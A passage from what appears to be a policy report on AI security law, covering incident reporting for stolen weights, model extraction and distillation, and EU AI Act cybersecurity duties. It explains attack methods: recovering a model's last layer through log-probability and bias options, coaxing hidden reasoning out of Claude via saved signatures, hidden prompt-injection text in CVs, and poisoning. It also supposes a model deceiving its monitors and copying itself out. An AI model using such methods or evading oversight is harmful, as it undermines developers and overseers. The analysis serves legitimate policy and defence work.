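- Harm from a catastrophic risk. This requires actual harm, and the model itself must have done something on a short list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. In this case the model did nothing.
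- Loss of control of a model. This too counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception by a model that gets round its developer's controls or monitoring. No injury is necessary, but the deceiver has to be the model, and here it was a person.

Oddly, the developer does not have to tell the states when a person takes the weights, though it might well have had to report the incident if the model had tricked the monitoring system and copied itself out. That duty would apply only if the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

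The 24-hour rule does not cover the theft either, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if the thief announced that he would use the model in an attack the next day, the theft would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident until someone was hurt.

Suppose a criminal gang uses the stolen copy to attack a water company, and two people fall ill. If the developer learns enough on 10 June to connect their illness with the theft, it must report by 13 June in New York and Illinois and by 25 June in California, more than three months after the theft. But it may never make the connection, because the gang runs the copy on its own machines and the developer has no record of the queries.

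The developer may stay silent until then, but New York and Illinois both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about whether it follows its framework. Both states exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that advertised its perfect security record in May would risk violating these laws. If the intruder got in because the company had ignored its own framework, that failure is a separate violation.

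The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reasonably believed that a stolen model posed such a danger could report it without fear of dismissal, even if the company did not have to report it.

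None of the four instruments requires the developer to tell its customers. If the intruder had also taken the version fine-tuned for the hospital, the hospital would have to rely on its contract, or on data protection law if patients' information was involved.

### Whether to wait for harm

New York's original trigger was wider than this one. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a safety incident as an event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and named compromised or released weights among the causes. The theft in the example would probably have qualified. The amendment that replaced this definition became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026).

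There are decent reasons to require reports only when unauthorised access causes harm. "Unauthorised access" in its ordinary sense includes an engineer who opens the wrong folder, or a researcher whose permission ran out the day before. A company with thousands of staff could have many such events each month, and a small state office that received reports of them all might overlook the one that mattered. Each report also describes a weakness in a developer's defences, so a collection of them would be worth stealing. Finally, it is harder for a company to dispute that someone was injured than that a breach was "serious", which is a matter of judgement.

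Most of these objections apply to reporting every instance of access, and much less to reporting the theft of a whole model. Even if leaks of leading models are several times more common than the one or two that RAND counted, developers required to report the copying of frontier weights would file a handful of reports a year.

The argument against the harm trigger is that, under the three state laws, a government would learn of a theft only after the first attack. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, so the government needs to know before that attack, while it can still warn other developers about the flaw that let the thief in, try to trace him before he sells the weights, and tell hospitals and water companies what to prepare for.

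The harm trigger also fits badly with the legislatures' own reasons for requiring reports. New York's findings describe timely reports as essential for alerting authorities promptly to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". SB 53, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), similarly finds that reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". These definitions leave out the risk from a stolen frontier model held by an unknown person, which is surely an emerging risk.

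A law could require developers to report whenever they have good reason to believe that someone has copied or altered a frontier model's weights, while keeping the condition of harm for mere access. Developers would then have to report thefts, but not harmless mistakes such as an engineer opening the wrong folder. New York might not need a new statute, because the RAISE Act allows the office that administers it to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. A developer could object that such a rule would bring back what the legislature had just removed.

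### Detecting and dating a theft

The laws start their reporting deadlines at different points. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. Illinois counts from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, which counted 72 hours from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. The Act's amended text lists both determination and reasonable belief as starting points, joined by "or".

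The choice can change the deadline considerably. In the example, the security team had a reasonable belief on 24 March and confirmation on 3 April. If someone had been hurt by 24 March, and the developer knew it, Illinois would have required a report by 27 March. In New York, the developer could argue that the deadline was 6 April. The office would presumably answer that the earlier date applies, since otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its conclusion.

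It is hard to tell when a developer has even a reasonable belief that its weights were stolen, because a thief copies them and leaves the original in place. Logs may show that an account opened the files without showing whether a copy left the developer's systems, and a skilled intruder may have edited the logs. If the thief hides the data in the model's answers, the evidence is statistical. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a monitor with less than a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, but if real thefts are very rare, a developer that watches hundreds of servers with such a monitor may still find that most of its alarms are false. An alarm is a reason to investigate, and the developer may not form the belief that starts the reporting period until days later.

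The date of the theft can be just as uncertain. New York and Illinois both require a report to give the date of the incident, but a theft carried out a little each day for a year has no single date. If the developer discovers a theft only years later, it may have already deleted the logs that would show when the copying began. Both states let a developer amend its first report, so the developer can estimate the date and correct it later.

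Reporting deadlines depend on what a developer knows, so a company that looks less carefully for incidents has fewer deadlines to meet. The Code reduces the temptation to look less carefully by requiring intrusion detection and a team to respond to alerts. The state laws require a large developer to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but their definition of these incidents excludes a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. A developer in New York or Illinois could therefore comply with the incident rules without any system for detecting the theft of its weights.

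## Copying a model through its own interface

A customer with an account can carry out model extraction without breaking in, because the answers he receives contain information about the model. In exact recovery, he uses them to calculate some of the model's actual parameters. In distillation, he trains his own model on the answers until it behaves like the original, without learning the original's parameters. Researchers have exactly recovered only small parts of commercial language models. Distillation can transfer much more of a model's abilities, and in 2026 American developers accused Chinese rivals of using it on a huge scale.

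### Recovering the last layer

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of *h* numbers. Its last layer is a matrix, W, which converts that vector into a score for each of the *l* words in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden vector

A language model's last layer multiplies a hidden vector of width *h* by a matrix W, which has *l* rows and *h* columns, to give a score to each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The width *h* is much smaller than *l*. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference to recover the last layer of commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

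For example, in a toy model with five words and a width of two, three queries might produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns, not these vectors or W.

| Word | Row of W | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| cough | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| pain | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| urgent | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
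| rest | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

Column C is exactly twice column B minus column A. A fourth query would also give a mixture of A and B, because every hidden vector contains only two numbers. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stays at two however many queries the attacker stacks, so he has learned the hidden width. In general, the rank of the stacked scores can't exceed *h*. It equals *h* once he has sent enough varied queries, provided that W has rank *h*, as it almost always does.

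The attacker also has most of the information in W. Columns A and B together equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the first two hidden vectors. He can't work out that matrix, because a different W with different hidden vectors would give the same scores. He therefore recovers W only up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is a perfect mixture of others. Carlini and colleagues instead computed the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the scores, and looked for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it came at 757, and they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

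Commercial interfaces did not return every score. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely words and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen words. An attacker could add a large bias to four words, pushing them into the top five beside a reference word. Subtracting the reference word's log probability from that of each biased word cancels the term that softmax added, and subtracting the known bias leaves the difference between their original scores. By repeating this for the whole vocabulary, four words at a time, the attacker could obtain every word's score relative to the reference word.

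Carlini and colleagues tried this on five models with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
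| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last layer holds a small share of a model's parameters, about 262 million in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, or 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because the calculations there are not linear. The attack was still the first to extract precise parameters from a deployed commercial language model. A model's width is also a clue to its overall size.

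OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can remove the bias option, or make the attack about ten times as expensive by refusing requests that combine that option with log probabilities. Withholding log probabilities does not prevent the attack while the bias option remains. The best attack without log probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the best attack that used them.

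Each of these changes makes the service less useful to honest customers. Some use the bias option to force answers into a fixed format, and a list of forbidden words would only partly replace it. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful to everyone. A provider could also add fake dimensions filled with random noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide and barely affected its predictions. Carlini and colleagues describe these drawbacks but, apart from some preliminary experiments with noise, do not measure them.

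### How distillation works

To distil a model, the copier writes prompts covering the desired skills, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains their own model (the student) to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The student can have a different architecture, and it may stay weak at anything the prompts did not cover.

Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful for distillation because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. The stronger model can also create training tasks or grade the student's attempts. Withholding every score from the interface does little to stop distillation, since the text of the answers that users receive can itself serve as training data.

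### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

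Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A longer account followed in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

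| Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
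| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic said MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect such conversations, but gave no new total for MiniMax.

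Several companies wanted Claude's reasoning, which the interface withholds. Instead of the full text, it returns a signature, a code the server can use to look up the reasoning in a later request. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Both companies also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

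OpenAI wrote to a US House committee about DeepSeek and other Chinese firms on 12 February, and on 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. On 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) also accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. Their advisory lists which models each firm targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. MeriTalk reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

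### Replies and evidence

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba, which Anthropic first accused in a letter in June, did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

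*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes the fullest rebuttal, from Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common but objects to the use of false accounts and forbidden access, so the technique's popularity does not rebut its complaint.

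Outsiders can't check the main evidence, because it consists of logs on the accusers' own servers. The advisory from American agencies offers some corroboration, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' data. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it competes with the companies it accuses, and in February it used its findings to argue for export controls it already supported.

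Better safeguards against distillation helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to a person familiar with the company's plans quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source is anonymous, but if the account is accurate, it suggests that Z.ai had been using distillation.

Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected, and some of Moonshot's only served its customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise says the disclosures don't show how important distillation is to China's AI sector. The White House said in a memo of 23 April that the copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according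 to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### Defences against distillation

Rate limits do little against a copier with thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. An honest company running coding agents could easily send more from one account. Halving the limit would force the copier to open twice as many accounts, but it would also interrupt the developer's busiest customers.

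Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless once but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Repetition alone proves little, because a hospital's triage assistant also sends thousands of nearly identical prompts about a narrow subject. Anthropic does not say in either of its reports how often its detectors flag honest customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often defeated detectors of this kind, and that pooling all users' queries to find coordinated accounts creates privacy risks. The hospital's queries, for example, contain patients' symptoms.

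A developer can also alter its model's outputs so that they make worse training data, but answers that are good for customers are usually also good examples for training a copy. Reasoning is the main exception, because many customers need only the conclusion. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and with its Fable 5.1 model Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages some customers, since a doctor who wants to know why the assistant rated a case as urgent can see only a summary.

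Such defences have to work nearly every time. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Stronger safeguards may also lead copiers to target other models. Zhipu reportedly gave up on copying the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

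Watermarks and fingerprints may help to prove copying afterwards, though they don't prevent it. To watermark text, the developer's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. Suppose an unrelated model would choose favoured words 50 percent of the time, and a suspected copy chooses them 5,200 times in 10,000. If the choices are independent, an unrelated model would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of a result that high.

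Traces of a developer's watermark in a student model are good evidence that the student learned from the developer's text, but not that its maker opened false accounts, because the text could have come from a public website or a reseller. The copier can also weaken the watermark by having another model paraphrase the answers. Watermarks work poorly where only one word will do, which is often the case in computer code. Coding was among the skills that the Chinese companies allegedly wanted most.

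A fingerprint is an odd answer to a rare question, such as an invented name for an imaginary disease. The developer gives it only to accounts it suspects of copying its model. If a rival's model later gives the same answer, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the copier may filter out the odd answers, and if the suspicion was wrong, the developer has given an honest customer false information, a risk no hospital would accept.

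Identity checks directly target the false accounts. Anthropic now requires some users to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. It has also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, whose programmes copiers had exploited most. Much of the burden falls on these groups and on legitimate users who don't want to give an AI company their identity documents. Copiers can get round the checks with stolen access keys. They can also buy conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* gives as one reason copying is hard to stop entirely.

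### The export-control directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government briefly made nationality a condition of access to two AI models. On 12 June, three days after the public launch of Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security but gave no specific details, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

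Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying with the order, though the order did not require a general shutdown. A developer may know a customer's billing address and the country he is in but not his nationality. If the customer is a company, the developer would need to know the nationality of each employee who uses the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore advises businesses, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need controls to check nationality.

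The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert records. The government didn't explain its concern in detail, so the episode is not clear evidence of a policy against distillation. It does show that when a developer can't apply a strict identity rule selectively, people the rule isn't aimed at can lose access, as American customers did. A hospital whose triage assistant ran on one of these models would have had to switch to another model or go back to paper.

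### Contracts, secrets, copyright and sanctions

Contract law gives developers their clearest claim. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that most leading providers of closed models forbid customers to distil them. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the developer's terms. An American court's judgment is also hard to enforce in China. Under criminal law, breaching the terms is probably not unauthorised access after *Van Buren*, but the case against someone who uses a stolen key is much stronger.

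Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights qualify, but distillation doesn't reveal them, and answers that any customer can obtain are not secret. American law also allows reverse engineering, although it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection, because Anthropic encrypts it and the accused companies allegedly used tricks and false identities to obtain it.

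Copyright is less likely to help the developer. American law requires a human author, so a developer probably has no copyright in text its model generated by itself. Developers' terms also commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the answers.

Governments can also use export controls. The US Entity List requires exporters to get a licence before supplying listed companies with controlled technology such as advanced chips. On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba for suspected chip diversion, not distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nine days earlier, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass a bill against model theft and the government to list the companies that distil (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Another bill, introduced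 in October, would have NIST work with industry to define a distillation attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A definition would help because the same technique is lawful when a developer uses it on its own model.

### Whether distillation is theft

The claim that distillation is theft depends on three premises:

1. The answers, or the abilities they teach, belong to the developer.
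2. The copier took them without permission.
3. The developer is worse off as a result.

If the accusations are true, lack of permission is the easiest to establish, because the companies knew that Anthropic did not serve China and used false names to get round the ban. Some of the proxy services allegedly used stolen cards and keys, which is ordinary theft, although the victims are the owners of those cards and keys rather than Anthropic.

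Ownership is much harder to show. The developer has no clear copyright in the answers and still has its weights. The copier gains an ability, such as skill at debugging code, and nobody owns an ability in general. The law also often lets competitors benefit from each other's spending, even when a developer has spent a great deal of money making its model capable. For example, a restaurant can't stop a rival from tasting its food and working out the recipe.

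The developer may well be worse off, because a rival can offer similar abilities at a lower price, but ordinary competition has that effect too. The size of the loss depends on how much the student model learned from distillation, which nobody has publicly measured. The developer may also have been paid for the queries. On the evidence so far, fraud and breach of contract describe the conduct better than theft.

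Critics also reply that the developers trained their own models on other people's work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the same firms have been widely accused of using data without permission, and Tom's Hardware mentions pirated books and articles copied from the web. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi and other models to produce early training data.

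This reply doesn't excuse false accounts, since one company's wrong does not give another permission to deceive it. It is much stronger against the premise about ownership. A developer that thinks it may learn from a novelist's books without her consent can't easily claim that a rival steals by learning from its model's answers. The developer could point out that the rival broke an agreement, whereas it had no agreement with the novelist, but then its complaint is about the agreement, not property. Some websites also forbid copying in their terms, so a developer that relies on this distinction must have respected those terms itself.

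The case for government action can rest on the harm a copied model could do, rather than on theft. Just Security bases it on the national interest in keeping the extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. If that is correct, the danger would be the same even if the copier had paid for every query under their own name.

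## The duty of appropriate cybersecurity for AI systems

Most companies that sell AI systems in the European Union have never trained a frontier model. Article 15 of the AI Act sets their main security duty if their systems are high-risk. High-risk uses include filtering job applications and triaging emergency patients, as the hospital's assistant does. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. It doesn't define "appropriate", and European standards bodies are still working out how a company could prove it has reached that level.

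### Who owes the duty, and from when

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An employer that only uses a recruitment system is a deployer and has lighter duties. A provider outside Europe must also comply if it sells its system in the EU.

Many providers build on a general-purpose model from another company, but they remain responsible for the whole system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. A third-party model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps draw up a shortlist, and a person makes the final decision. The provider has to show that the system is secure, although it may know very little about how the developer trained the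 model. The AI Act requires the developer to share some information, but Punzi and colleagues warn that gaps may remain.

These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU approved in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and emergency triage. The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

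### Three sentences of different strength

Paragraph 5 of Article 15 contains the cybersecurity duty, in three sentences:

1. High-risk systems must be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" exploit a vulnerability to try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance.
2. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.
3. The solutions for weaknesses specific to AI must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of attacks.

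An outsider who uses a stolen password to change a recruitment system's scores is clearly an unauthorised third party. An applicant who hides white text in his CV telling the model to rank him first is probably one too, because he had permission to send a CV but not to give the model instructions.

It is less clear whether "third parties" includes the provider's own staff, because an employee is not a third party in the ordinary sense. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a moderately protected system, so excluding them would leave a serious gap. A provider should probably not rely on this wording to ignore insiders, since Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without specifying who the attacker is.

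The word "alter" causes a similar problem. Copying a model's weights does not alter its use, outputs or performance, so the first sentence does not obviously cover theft. But the list in the third sentence includes confidentiality attacks, and recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". Theft is therefore probably covered, though mainly by the third sentence, which applies only "where appropriate".

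The table explains the items on the list. The Act does not define confidentiality attacks, so the table takes their meaning from prEN 18282, a draft European standard for Article 15 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

| Item in Article 15 | Meaning | Example in a recruitment system |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Fake past applications teach the model to favour a certain phrase |
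| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components | A downloaded model for reading CVs contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | An applicant hides text in a CV |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting or inferring secret information, such as training data or model parameters | A stranger works out that a particular person once applied for a job |
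| Model flaws | No definition | The model gives far too much weight to one word |

The last item is a weakness rather than an attack, and every model has flaws. The list omits prompt injection, although the hidden line in the CV fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake.

The qualifier in the second sentence determines how strong a measure must be. A system that ranks thousands of applicants for a bank needs more protection than one that helps a sports club find a part-time coach. "Where appropriate", in the third sentence, determines whether a particular measure is needed at all. A provider that never trains or fine-tunes a model could argue that it doesn't need a filter for poisoned training data. It would still have to meet the requirement in the first sentence, perhaps by testing the model it buys.

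### How a standard could make the duty testable

The AI Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the Commission's request. Following such a standard is voluntary but brings a presumption of conformity, which means that a regulator treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise (Help Net Security, *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment*, 2026). A provider that uses its own methods instead has to persuade the authorities that they are appropriate.

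The draft of prEN 18282 follows the structure of Article 15. It covers the five items listed there in turn and divides each into the Act's five tasks: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Further chapters cover testing and documentation, with sections on testing resistance to poisoning, how much a tester should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria.

The draft goes further than the Act in some places. It defines data poisoning to include tampering with documents that a system retrieves while running, and it also defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. Still, it covers threats specific to generative models in about one page, compared with 11 for the items that Article 15 names.

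CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The section on acceptance criteria shares one page with parts of four other sections, so it is unlikely to contain detailed thresholds for different kinds of system. A provider may replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a young field, but a regulator will have to judge many of the justifications individually.

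The draft also leaves out ordinary cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and networks. A provider could follow it fully and still lose its training data to someone with a stolen password. Under Recital 76, providers should take the underlying infrastructure into account as appropriate, so they need other standards alongside this one.

National standards bodies collected comments on the draft in the summer of 2026. The German enquiry ran from 15 May to 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A catalogue entry from around that time, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027 and lists the draft as not harmonised. Publication alone won't create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must first cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

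The AI Act's standards were originally due in April 2025. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the usual formal vote. They would address comments on such a draft only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company that told them in June 2026 that a requirement was too vague to test might therefore see the same wording in the first edition. They don't always skip the vote. A formal approval vote on a related quality management standard closed in June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*.

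The process has also drawn criticism from the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The German standards body charges at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

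The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices. Under *Recital 77* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements should also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The provider has to demonstrate this in its declaration of conformity, the document in which it formally states that a product is lawful.

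This saves a provider from proving the same thing twice, but its risk assessment must still cover attempts by unauthorised third parties to change the system's behaviour, including AI-specific methods such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

The Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect in December 2027 (Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, 2026), the same month that the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems start to apply. The Cyber Resilience Act's standards are also unfinished, though slightly further ahead than the AI Act's. The first, which sets out general principles for all kinds of products, came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation (the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). Seventeen others, in draft, cover products such as password managers, connected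 toys and smart home assistants.

This route may be of little use to a recruitment provider. The law covers remote data processing that supports a product's function, such as a cloud service that manages a smart lock, but it may not apply at all to a recruitment service that employers use only through a web browser.

### Voluntary standards and the example of access control

Britain has taken a voluntary approach. The government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles. It became one of the two main sources for EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and the government plans to update the Code to match the standard (the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). EN 304 223 also has 13 principles, covering a system from its design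 to the end of its life. It applies to systems based on deep neural networks, including generative AI (Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026).

EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so complying with it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the Act. A provider can still offer compliance as evidence of good practice. When ETSI published the standard in January 2026, the method for assessing compliance with it was still in development.

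A voluntary standard can become binding later. Australia's government often adopts ETSI standards, and since March 2026 its rules for smart devices have required manufacturers to meet security standards based on an earlier ETSI text, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). Australian agencies also belong to ETSI, so its AI standards could become binding there too.

In the United States, NIST is adapting its existing cybersecurity guidance to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular use, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running an agent. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists security outcomes for any organisation.

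To see how these texts differ, suppose an inspector wants to know who may change a recruitment system's training data.

| Text | Status | What it asks about access |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No particular measure, but the system must resist unauthorised third parties |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Leaves ordinary access control to other standards |
| UK Code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Review existing access controls and choose appropriate measures for interfaces, models, data and training pipelines |
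| NIST SP 800-53, the basis of the overlays | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for most companies | Give each person and program only the access that their tasks require |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the basis of the Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary for companies | Limit access to authorised people, services and hardware, in proportion to the risk |

Compliance with SP 800-53 is the easiest to check, because an inspector can compare a list of accounts with a list of tasks. The provider fails if, for example, a marketing assistant can edit the training data. The British wording requires a review and a choice of measures, so the provider could pass with a well-argued document. None of the texts sets how often the provider must check permissions, whereas the EU's code for the most capable models requires a check at least every six months.

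An accurate list of who can change the data, and why, would be useful evidence under every row of the table. A provider gains nothing by waiting for the final European standard before drawing one up.

### Proving that protection against poisoned data is appropriate

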